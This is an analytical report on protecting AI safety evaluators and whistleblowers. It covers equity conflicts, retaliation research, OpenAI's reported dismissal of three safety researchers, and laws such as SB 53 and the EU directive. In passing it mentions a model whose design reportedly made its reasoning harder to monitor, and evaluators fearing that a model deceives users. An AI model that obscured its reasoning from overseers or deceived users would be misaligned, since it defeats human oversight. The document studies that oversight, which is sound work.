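A clawback for misconduct can make it expensive to stay silent, the opposite of the incentive that OpenAI's exit agreements created. If concealing a dangerous test result gave the hypothetical overseer a 10% chance of losing her $3 million in vested shares, the expected cost of silence would rise by $300,000, as much as the threat of forfeiture had raised the cost of reporting.

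The difference depends on how the contract defines misconduct. If the definition includes "harming the company's reputation" or any breach of confidentiality, managers could use the clause against someone who had warned a regulator. A safer clause would list a few specific offences, such as falsifying or hiding test results, and exclude good-faith reports to the board or the authorities. Someone other than the managers the overseer may have criticised should also decide whether to take the shares.

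Even a narrow clause might lead some overseers to avoid finding out about problems, because they could lose money only for concealing what they know. By never running a test, they could avoid having to report a bad result or lie about it, much like the auditors in Gujarat who apparently skipped measurements. That is a reason to apply clawbacks mainly to executives who control the testing budget and the release, and to specify which tests those executives must commission.

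### Cash pay and the case for accepting shares

Even when vested shares are protected from forfeiture, their holders are still exposed to changes in the share price. Adam Scholl proposed the obvious remedy in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024). Scholl suspects that making AI safe is hard, but thinks that even if it is easy, companies may still have to get the basics right, and that they fail to do so when they pay risk evaluators in shares. One reader commented that because the change looks so easy, it would be revealing to see whether companies make it.

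Scholl raised this conflict in November 2025 with Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. Carlsmith agreed that it was real, and that shareholders with a say in the company's decisions could lose a great deal if the safe choice were to drop out of the AI race. He thought this was especially true of leaders, who have the most shares and influence. They might judge the evidence too favourably, or know what was best for the world and still prefer what was best for shareholders.

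Carlsmith nonetheless planned to accept Anthropic's shares and to reconsider after working there for a while. His reasons included the good he could do by donating the money, financial security, the freedom to choose later jobs or fund his own projects, and the chance to help his family and perhaps have children. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He also pointed out that being paid in cash instead of shares doesn't remove every conflict, since an employee might still keep quiet to protect her salary or avoid annoying her colleagues.

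He also raised a concern about recruitment. If safety staff alone gave up their shares without compensation, they would earn much less than the people who make models more powerful. Researchers who care about both safety and money might choose that work instead. This is a good argument against expecting individuals to refuse shares. It is much weaker against Scholl's proposal if the company replaces the shares with cash of equal value, which Carlsmith treats as a separate option.

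Equal value is hard to define. A safety researcher who took $1 million in cash instead of Anthropic shares at the February 2026 valuation of $350 billion would have missed a rise to roughly $4.3 million by November, or somewhat less after allowing for newly issued shares. The $1 million was a fair price when she chose it, and she would have been better off with the cash if the share price had collapsed. Looking back, she might still feel that her independence had cost her over $3 million, and colleagues deciding whether to follow her would notice.

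Companies could reduce this conflict of interest by paying evaluators in shares of a fund that invests in many industries. Evaluators would then benefit from general economic growth without depending much on one company. The fund wouldn't match the gains of the most successful AI company, but if evaluators can match those gains only by owning that company's shares, they can't do so without the conflict.

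Planning to donate the money can be a good reason to accept shares, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Carlsmith guessed that many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, should be glad that various Anthropic employees hadn't refused their shares, depending on how much they gave away and to whom. But an employee who plans to give away her $3 million in vested shares still has $60,000 less to give if the price falls by 2%. If she thinks her donations will save lives, she may find that loss harder to accept than a personal one, and she may feel less need to guard against the motive because it seems respectable.

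Such donations also create price exposure outside the companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation at OpenAI, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and that a further $40 billion a year of the funder's money depends on two stock-market listings. An evaluator who refuses all payments from AI companies could still have a donor who becomes much richer when those companies' shares rise. The influence is surely weaker than that of a personal holding, since no single evaluator is likely to notice how one report affects next year's grants. But the exposure affects many evaluators at once, so a second opinion from another organisation wouldn't necessarily correct for it.

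The strongest argument for accepting shares is that wealth gives an overseer freedom. With $3 million in the bank, she could spend $100,000 a year for 30 years, so she could risk annoying her employer. But shares provide this freedom only once she can sell them. Until then she has most of the risk and little of the security. Letting safety staff sell early would therefore reduce their price exposure and give them something to live on if they lost their jobs.

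Some of the people who have resigned over safety may have benefited from this freedom. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, notes that AI researchers who quit earlier, particularly at Google, left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. But they may also have waited for it to vest before speaking, and a warning that comes a year late may be useless to whoever had to decide about the release.

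The weakness in Carlsmith's plan is that he would be judging his own conflict of interest while he had a stake in the answer. The advisers who valued a fictional company badly underestimated how much their role had swayed them. A person who postpones the decision about her shares may also find them harder to give up after the price has risen. She could reduce this problem by setting conditions in advance, such as selling as soon as she gets a say in releases, and telling someone who would hold her to them.

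### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September 2026 over his fears about AI. Mills reports that he had worked there for four months and left two months before his stock would have begun to vest. In a post viewed over 115 million times, he warned that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was answering the suspicion that dire warnings about AI are a kind of advertising, because a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful. If that suspicion is right, people who hold shares don't always gain by being reassuring. They might exaggerate a model's capabilities while playing down any problem that would delay its release. Giving up the shares made Coxon's warning more credible to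 people who worried about exaggeration, whatever effect it had on his own judgment.

His resignation shows that unvested shares don't keep everybody from leaving. It is weaker evidence of whether they keep people from reporting problems, because he lost Anthropic shares by leaving, and his public warning didn't add to that loss. An overseer who wants to stay and object is in a different position, since she may lose her job for objecting.

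Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners in the future. He wasn't revealing a finding the company had hidden, so his case can't show how strongly owning shares discourages people from disclosing such findings.

He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. They may have made it easier to leave Anthropic, but they also gave him a financial stake in how people received his warning. The shares would probably lose value if the warning led governments to slow down the whole industry, but they might gain if it damaged only Anthropic. There is no sign that either possibility influenced him. But a conflict-of-interest rule that covered only shares in a person's current employer would have missed this stake, and many overseers have worked for more than one AI company.

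## The cost of speaking up: the evidence from whistleblowers

Unlike Coxon, most whistleblowers still have a job to lose when they first report wrongdoing at the organisation they work for. Too few people at AI companies have done this to support any statistics. But economists have studied thousands of employees who reported fraud, unsafe workplaces or harassment, and this research gives some idea of what people lose by speaking up and whether more of them do it when they have less to lose.

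### How employers react

Much of the evidence comes from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which the US Congress passed during the Civil War to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. The law allows a private person to sue a company for defrauding the government and keep between 15% and 30% of any money recovered. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, examined more than 5,000 of these lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, over half of them about federal health spending. They obtained the court documents for 1,335 suits that current or former employees had filed.

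In those documents, 897 employees described raising the problem inside the company first, usually with a supervisor or top management. By their account, companies ignored the problem in 61% of cases and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. Companies fired 505 of them, or 56%, and another 99 quit. Fewer than a third reported no retaliation. The paper's firing rate of 37% is a share of the 1,355 reactions the employees listed, and many employees listed more than one.

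The government keeps these lawsuits secret from the company at first, often for about two years. Much of the retaliation was therefore probably a response to concerns employees had raised internally. Safety staff at AI companies also do most of their reporting internally.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales had reported worse outcomes for whistleblowers in 2010. They studied 216 frauds at large American companies and found that employees had uncovered 17% of them, more than auditors or the SEC had. They could trace what happened to only 17 employee whistleblowers. According to Dey and colleagues, 82% of these were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed, and Dyck and his co-authors concluded that such employees "seem to lose outright from whistleblowing".

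The smaller study's figure is 14 people out of 17, which is consistent with a true rate between about 57% and 96%. In the larger study, up to 76% were fired, quit or were demoted, depending on how many people had more than one of these experiences. So the two studies roughly agree about how employers react. They differ mainly over how badly the whistleblowers fared in later years, which the larger study covered in more detail.

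Both studies probably overstate the danger of raising a concern. A company that thanks an employee and fixes the problem rarely ends up in court or in a famous scandal, and someone who has already lost her job has less to lose by suing. People who are suing a company also have reason to stress how badly it treated them, and fewer than 30% of the suits ended in a settlement, so many of these accounts were never confirmed. On the other hand, employees who correctly foresaw that speaking up would ruin them may have kept quiet, and so appear in neither study. The 56% describes people whose complaints went so badly that they sued, which makes it a poor estimate of the risk to an AI researcher who tells her manager about a worrying test result.

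### The years afterwards

To trace the whistleblowers' later careers, Dey and colleagues found 89 of them on a professional networking site. On average they started a new job about a year after leaving the old one. The next job was as good or better for 52% of them and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. But people whose careers have collapsed may not keep an online profile, and people who do keep one usually describe their jobs as favorably as they can.

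The study also used public records to compare 86 of the whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age and position at the same company. The whistleblowers' incomes were about 7% lower in the first year and 8.6% lower over ten years, a loss of roughly $6,500 a year. In the first year they were also more likely to face a court judgment or a creditor's claim on their property. They were no more likely to go bankrupt, divorce or get into trouble with the law.

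"Income" here means the median income of the neighbourhood where a person lived, so if a whistleblower lost half her salary but stayed in her house, the data would show no loss. The true fall could well be larger than the measured one. Neighbourhood income hardly changed in the year after the lawsuit across the often-quoted sample of 1,168 whistleblowers, but this result is less informative than the sample size suggests, because the researchers had no matched colleagues to compare with most of them.

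Over ten years, middle managers who spoke up lost 7.8% and ordinary employees lost 9.5%, a small difference given the size of the samples. Companies also retaliated about equally against all ranks. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a short summary of this research, Dey and her co-authors write that middle and upper managers don't appear to suffer substantial costs. The detailed figures support this only for upper managers, of whom there were just six.

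A well-paid AI researcher who is fired for speaking up may lose more in unvested shares than in salary. If the company fired the hypothetical overseer with $2 million in unvested shares, she would immediately lose about 300 times what the average whistleblower loses in a year. Few of the people in these lawsuits can have had that much at stake, since most were ordinary employees and the median American employee of a listed company earned about $50,000 a year.

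### When losing a job costs less

If people stay silent because they fear losing their income, they should speak up more when the government replaces more of it. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits, which each American state sets for itself. In the simple model of speaking up, higher benefits reduce the loss from retaliation without changing its likelihood, since employers can still fire people. This study is about as close as anyone has come to testing the effect of financial security by itself.

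When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Inspectors also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints must have been about real hazards. The effect was concentrated in companies with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where the researchers expected retaliation to be more likely. That makes other explanations less plausible. For instance, if a state had become stricter about safety in the same year it raised benefits, complaints should have increased at well-run companies too.

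Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied a change in the opposite direction, North Carolina's sharp cut to unemployment benefits in 2013. Nobody can count unreported harassment, so they looked at how selective victims were about filing complaints. If only people with the strongest cases complain, a larger share of complaints will have merit. Selectivity rose by more than 30% after the cut, which suggests that more victims with weaker but possibly genuine cases were keeping quiet. Victims also became more selective when unemployment rose and a new job was harder to find.

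According to Dahl and Knepper (2026), in *Unemployment Insurance, Starting Salaries, and Jobs*, the most that a laid-off worker in North Carolina could collect fell from about $14,000 to $7,000 or less. These sums are modest, since Anthropic spends about $7,000 on an average employee every two days. Yet the cut seems to have frightened people in other ways too, as new employees accepted starting salaries about 5.5% lower than at the same companies' sites in other states.

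The benefit studies don't show how much pressure AI researchers with millions at stake are under to keep quiet. The workers in these studies may have feared being unable to pay the rent, but a researcher with $3 million in the bank doesn't have that fear. If hardship silences people, she already has all the security she needs, but if the size of the loss does, she may be among the least secure employees in the country. The studies can't separate these explanations, because for ordinary workers a larger loss also means more hardship.

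A safety complaint also differs from most AI evaluations. A worker who reports a missing guardrail can cite a rule and have an inspector check, but an evaluator who thinks a model might deceive its users may have neither a rule to cite nor an inspector to call. Better financial security might therefore increase reporting less among evaluators than among such workers. Complaints to a regulator are also weak evidence of whether people became franker in the memos and meetings where companies make most safety decisions.

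Employees also need to believe that someone will act on their reports. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that many workers have never heard of the regulator's whistleblower programme or doubt that it would investigate. Regulators increasingly try to change this with press releases that describe how whistleblowers contributed to past cases. If this works, it is a much cheaper way to encourage reporting than unemployment insurance, but it does not help someone who loses her job.

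### Protecting the job itself

Legal protection is meant to prevent dismissal, rather than reduce the financial loss from it as unemployment benefits do. From the 1970s, courts in many American states made an exception to at-will employment that barred employers from firing people for claiming compensation for an injury or, later, for whistleblowing. Fifteen states had the exception by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Because states adopted it at different times, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, could compare states that had adopted it with those that hadn't yet.

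Workplace injuries and illnesses fell by 11% to 13% after a state adopted the exception. The fall began the following year and lasted several years, and employers also complied better with safety rules. They probably expected workers to use their new freedom to complain, so they removed hazards first. Counting reports would miss this benefit, just as counting court rulings would miss the bills that Hamilton thought legislators would moderate in advance.

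Johnson and colleagues didn't measure how many workers spoke up, and they can't separate the effect of protecting whistleblowers from that of protecting injured workers who claimed compensation. But they found that the strength of the protection mattered. Under the courts' exception, a fired worker could win punitive damages, which can far exceed her lost wages. State legislatures usually passed weaker protections, which had less consistent effects. Under those laws, injuries fell more where employers faced larger penalties.

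A legal right can do little for workers when violating it carries no penalty. The federal workplace safety law, for example, forbids retaliation but does not fine employers who retaliate. In a 1990 survey, fewer than 10% of the government's safety inspectors said that workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

The courts' exception also reduced injuries much more in unionised workplaces. A union can explain the law to a worker and help her file a claim. Most AI researchers have no union, though they can more easily afford a lawyer.

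### Paying people to report

Rewards are meant to outweigh the loss rather than prevent it. Dey and colleagues studied their effect using three appeals-court decisions that made False Claims Act suits more lucrative in some parts of the country. One decision, in 2002, let whistleblowers recover more than the amount alleged in their first complaint.

Courts in the affected areas then received about 7% more suits, although the estimate was only marginally significant. The share that ended in a settlement rose by three percentage points, from an average of about 18%, and the government spent over a third longer investigating. The researchers take this as a sign that the extra suits were worth investigating. They may be right, but they seem to have recorded zero settlements and zero investigation time for courts with no suits in a given year. If so, both measures would have risen somewhat just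 because more courts had a suit.

Dey and colleagues found no evidence for the common fear that rewards will tempt employees to go straight to the authorities without giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The proportion of suits in which the employee had first complained internally stayed about the same, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large drop.

They calculate that an average suit brings the whistleblower about $140,000, after allowing for the chance that it fails. That compares well with an income loss of $65,000 over ten years, even with a year's wages added for the time spent looking for work. But a few large payments account for the average. Over 70% of suits brought no settlement, and successful whistleblowers waited about four years for their money. Somebody with a mortgage would probably prefer insurance against lost income to the chance of a large payment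 years later.

Rewards would be harder to use for AI oversight. An expected $140,000 would cover only about a third of the $400,000 that the hypothetical overseer stood to lose, on average, from the risk of dismissal alone. The researchers suspect that the rewards are too small to attract upper managers. The rewards are also a share of recovered money, and there would be nothing to recover if an evaluator stopped a model before its release, because it wouldn't have cost the government anything. Overseers also need to report small doubts all the time, and those reports would earn nothing.

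A large reward could also create a new bias. An evaluator who would receive $5 million if regulators fined the developer has a stake in finding the model dangerous, and the experiments on auditors and advisers give no reason to think she would be unaffected by that stake. This is presumably why Kalkar and colleagues don't want to pay evaluators by the number of faults they find. Rewards seem better suited to exposing a deliberate cover-up, because documents can settle whether it happened.

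### Unfounded claims

The usual objection to protecting whistleblowers is that bad employees will abuse the protection. Someone who expects to be fired for poor work can accuse her boss of misconduct, and any later dismissal will look like retaliation.

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) modelled this problem in *Whistleblower Protection* and tested the model in the laboratory. In the model, an employer decides whether to break the rules, an employee decides whether to report it, and a prosecutor decides whether to investigate the report. The employer can then dismiss the employee unless she has protection. Some employees are unproductive, and the employer would like to dismiss them in any case.

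Their main comparison was between having no protection, protecting anyone who files a report, and protecting people only if an investigation confirms the misbehaviour. Some invented numbers show why the rule matters. Suppose that 20 out of 100 employers break the rules, that half the employees who see this would report it without protection, and that 30% of employees expect to be fired for poor work. If all the employees then follow their interests, the prosecutor receives these reports:

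| Who gets protection | True reports | Unfounded reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Anyone who files a report | 20 | 24 | 45% |
| Only those whose claim is confirmed | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Protecting everyone who reports doubles the number of true reports, but the prosecutor has to find them among a larger number of unfounded ones. If investigations are expensive, she may start to ignore reports, and employers will then have less to fear.

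The participants behaved much like this. Both kinds of protection made employees more willing to report real misbehaviour. When filing a report was enough to earn protection, there were many unfounded claims and prosecutors responded to reports less often. Contrary to the model's prediction, employers misbehaved no less than they did when employees had no protection. When the report had to be confirmed, unfounded claims were much rarer and employers behaved better. A third rule, which protected employees as soon as a report led to an investigation, whatever the investigation found, worked no better than protecting everyone who filed.

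These results are a serious warning about rules that make protection easy to get, as many existing laws do. American and British law generally protect people who reasonably believed that something was wrong, even if they were mistaken. But the experiment may exaggerate the problem, because it treated every report as reasonable, whereas a real court would reject the weakest claims. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that American officials dismissed 56% of nearly 28,000 retaliation cases between 2006 and 2016. A sincere employee can also fail to prove why her employer fired her, so this figure doesn't measure how many accusations were false.

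Requiring proof also harms some whistleblowers whose reports are true. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, describes a German nurse who correctly reported fraud by her employer and lost her job. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

The proof requirement would be even worse for AI overseers, because they often have to speak before they know whether they are right. An overseer who faces a 20% chance of losing $300,000 for speaking up has an expected loss of $60,000. If the law protects her only when her warning proves correct, and she is 50% sure of it, her expected loss is $30,000. If she is only 10% sure, it is $54,000, so the protection is worth very little to her. Yet the board should hear about a 10% chance that a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

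A better way to discourage unfounded claims may be to stop making protection depend on a claim. The extra unemployment benefits went to people who had lost their jobs, whether or not they had complained, so nobody could get them by inventing a hazard. Similarly, an evaluator with secure tenure from her first day gains no extra protection by raising a false alarm, although her employer will also find it harder to dismiss her for poor work.

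## Protecting safety staff from dismissal

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the three say it punished them for being outspoken about safety and for working closely with outside researchers. None of them had tenure protection that would have required OpenAI to prove its reasons to anyone before dismissing them.

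### The dispute at OpenAI

During METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that summer, Korbak was its technical contact inside OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Both also wanted to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

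On 1 September, the news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder to read. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, reportedly with messages set to disappear.

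OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a statement quoted by NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that the researchers had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

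Korbak, Balesni and Wang describe narrower reasons for their dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said or done wrong. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three write that Wang had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They say she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They also deny being the source for The Information, and say its article undermined their efforts to agree limits on unmonitorable models with other companies.

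Nobody denies that Korbak talked to METR, that Balesni dealt with people at other organisations or that Wang opened the email. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether the three had permission and whether these acts were the real reason for the dismissals. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. They presumably mean without permission, since Korbak's job was to help METR examine internal records.

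OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks the three dismissed safety staff mishandled. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. Korbak says it gave him nothing in writing either. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that the Democrats wanted answers by 13 November, but such a letter doesn't oblige a company to reply. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

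### Retaliation or enforcement

Much of what is known about the case would look the same whether OpenAI was retaliating or enforcing its rules. An AI company has good reason to protect its designs, and police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting room. Preventing theft is also part of safety. An investigator who finds that staff sent disappearing messages to an outsider can't easily rule out a leak. But a manager who wanted to get rid of three persistent critics would probably also accuse them of mishandling information, since people who work with outside evaluators handle sensitive information all the time.

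The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. Suppose the company had found that twelve people used disappearing messages with outsiders and had dismissed only the three best-known safety advocates among them. The chance of picking exactly those three at random would be 1 in 220. Dismissing only them would be strong evidence of retaliation, unless their messages were worse than the others'. If only these three had sent such messages, or if OpenAI had also dismissed salespeople for it, the company's account would be much more believable.

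The dates of the rules also matter because, according to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was still developing its policies for working with outside investigators during the Hugging Face investigation. A written rule from before the summer that clearly forbade what Korbak did would count heavily against him. It would also help to know whether the security team began with everyone who knew about Astra's design or with a list of names. Greenblatt could describe what he received, though he is not a neutral witness.

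Both accounts could be partly true. A company may search the phones of employees who have annoyed it and dismiss them for a real violation that it would have forgiven in anyone else. Other employees would still learn that it is safer to keep quiet.

A similar dispute followed OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, also for alleged leaking, as The Decoder reported. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi relays his claim that he had also refused to sign a letter demanding the board's resignation, but warns that this is only one side. Two such cases make a pattern of retaliation somewhat more plausible. However, safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so even a leak policy applied in good faith would affect them more often.

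### Whether colleagues became afraid to speak

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals, and how the company talked about them, have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This is plausible but hard to check. The three had already left, so they must have relied on what people told them, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. Petition signatures could provide a rough comparison. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. If far fewer of them signed a similar petition now, fear would be one explanation, though some might have changed their minds.

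The fear doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. Suppose an employee would lose $300,000 if dismissed and thinks a warning has a 5% chance of changing the outcome. In the simple model of speaking up, if she puts the risk of dismissal at 5%, she speaks whenever she values the change at more than $300,000. If the news from OpenAI raises her estimate of that risk to 20%, the threshold rises to $1.2 million. The threshold also rises if she fully believes OpenAI's explanation but can't tell which conversations with METR would break the rules.

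The letter's most practical request may therefore be that OpenAI state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. A strict but clear rule would at least let employees know when they are safe, but it would do little for oversight if it forbade them to give evaluators the information they need.

Warnings can also fail for reasons other than fear, even when employees speak candidly to people who could fix the problem. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

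### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the first American law written to protect AI safety staff from retaliation. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at a developer of the most powerful models. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an accountant who came across a hidden test result would not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the accountant if she reasonably believed she was reporting a breach of the law.

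SB 53 protects employees who report either of two concerns. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The second is that the developer has violated SB 53. In either case, an employee with reasonable cause for her belief is protected even if she turns out to be wrong.

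The second kind of concern is probably more useful in everyday oversight. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A researcher who finds that her company skipped a test it had promised in its framework can report that breach without having to argue that the model could kill 50 people. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

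Employees may take these concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone in authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter.

If a dismissed employee sues, she must show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This test suits cases of mixed motives well. A company that could only say it had lost trust in her would probably fail, while one that could show it always dismissed people for the same breach would have a good defence. Either way, a judge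 would see records that outsiders have not seen in the OpenAI case.

A court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation while the case continues, and can order the developer to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. But the whistleblower provisions themselves set no fine for retaliation. This may limit their effect, since workplace injuries fell more where employers faced larger penalties for retaliating.

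### New York, Congress and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law, which won't do much for researchers who work in San Francisco. In some ways that law is better than SB 53. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law and falls far short of a catastrophe.

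Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about a violation of federal law involving AI, or about a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to the public. An employee dismissed for such a report could get her job back with double back pay, and her employer couldn't force her into private arbitration. If the Department of Labor didn't decide her case within about six months, she could take it to federal court. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

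The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants, shareholders and board members as well as employees. If a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, courts must presume the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. She doesn't need to show a link between the two, which makes the directive considerably more generous than SB 53 on this point. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, and an American employee of an American company may struggle to use it.

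Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed on the stock market. Since 2002, American law has barred listed companies from retaliating against people who report suspected fraud on shareholders. An employee who thought her company had misled investors about a failed safety test might be able to use this law. OpenAI's employees probably can't use it while the company remains private.

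### What the laws leave out

| | Does it cover contractors? | Does it cover dangers that break no law? | Does it cover telling an outside evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Only catastrophic ones | No |
| New York's labour law | Yes, individuals | Yes | No |
| The bill in Congress | Yes | Yes | No |
| The EU directive | Yes | No | Rarely |

AI companies hire outside specialists to attack their models, and these contractors may be the first to see what a model can do. California's SB 1047, a broader AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected them by counting contractors and even unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on the most serious risks.

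Protecting staff who report lawful but dangerous conduct is harder, because few laws set a standard for how safe an AI model has to be. A researcher may think her company is testing a model far too quickly, as the two OpenAI employees apparently did, without being able to name a rule it has broken. This gap in protection is smaller in Europe than the table suggests, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one may be a breach. In California, a researcher has the least protection when the harm she fears is serious but not catastrophic. If she thinks a model will help criminals steal $10 million, for example, that loss is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

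None of these laws gives employees a general right to talk to outside evaluators. Even if Korbak had been sure that Astra was catastrophically dangerous, SB 53 would have protected him for telling his manager or the attorney general, but not for telling METR. The EU directive protects disclosure to outsiders mainly when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The lack of a general right is understandable, since it would let employees leak confidential information to anyone who claimed to be an evaluator. But it is damaging, because evaluators often need employees to tell them which questions to ask. It will matter more when Illinois begins to require independent audits in 2028.

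Legislators could close this gap by protecting what employees tell an evaluator whom the company has hired or a regulator has approved. This would not open companies' secrets to everyone, because the evaluator would already have signed a confidentiality agreement. A contract could achieve nearly the same. For example, OpenAI and METR could agree in writing on the topics that staff may discuss and keep the conversations on a channel that stores them. Either the employee or the company could then use the record to prove whether she had kept to those topics.

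Lawsuits are also too slow to help with most safety decisions. A researcher who wins her case after three years will probably get some money, but the model she warned about will have been on the market long before then. A court would also have to value the shares she never received, which is difficult when their price changes so fast. British law, which applies to staff at Google DeepMind's head office in London, has a quicker remedy. An employee who believes that her employer dismissed her for whistleblowing can apply for interim relief within seven days. If the tribunal thinks she is likely to win, it can order the employer to take her back or keep paying her until the case is over.

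### What the companies promise

Company policies can offer more protection than the law does. Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" open letter asked for much broader protection. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they wanted companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

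The leading companies have promised less than that. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in 2024, offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith. Anthropic's October 2024 safety framework commits the company to an anonymous process for reporting breaches of the framework, and reports about the executive responsible for it can go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Alphabet and Meta have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation but weren't written with AI safety staff in mind.

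Anthropic's promises are the most specific about safety, and OpenAI's policy covers a wider range of misconduct. A weakness of both is that the company decides whether it has broken its promise. OpenAI had a policy against retaliation when it dismissed the three researchers, and it says it followed that policy. The researchers and their former colleagues can get an independent review of that claim only by going to court. A promise to send such disputes to an outside arbitrator, and to keep paying the employee in the meantime, would protect staff better than another statement that the company welcomes criticism.

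### Data protection officers

European law gives stronger protection to one kind of in-house overseer, the data protection officer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations that handle personal data to appoint an officer, who may be an ordinary employee, to check whether they comply with privacy law. Article 38(3) forbids the organisation to instruct the officer on how to do this work, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. Under official guidance from 2017, even a delayed promotion can count as a penalty. The officer also reports directly to the highest level of management.

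Article 38(3) has the same difficulty as the American laws, because it only forbids dismissal for a particular reason. An employer can claim it dismissed the officer for another reason, and a court then has to determine the real one. German law largely avoids this question. Whatever its motive, an organisation that has to appoint an officer can dismiss her only for a cause serious enough to justify ending her employment immediately. The protection lasts for a year after she leaves the role. Under a rule like this, OpenAI would have had to say what the three researchers did and show that it was serious misconduct.

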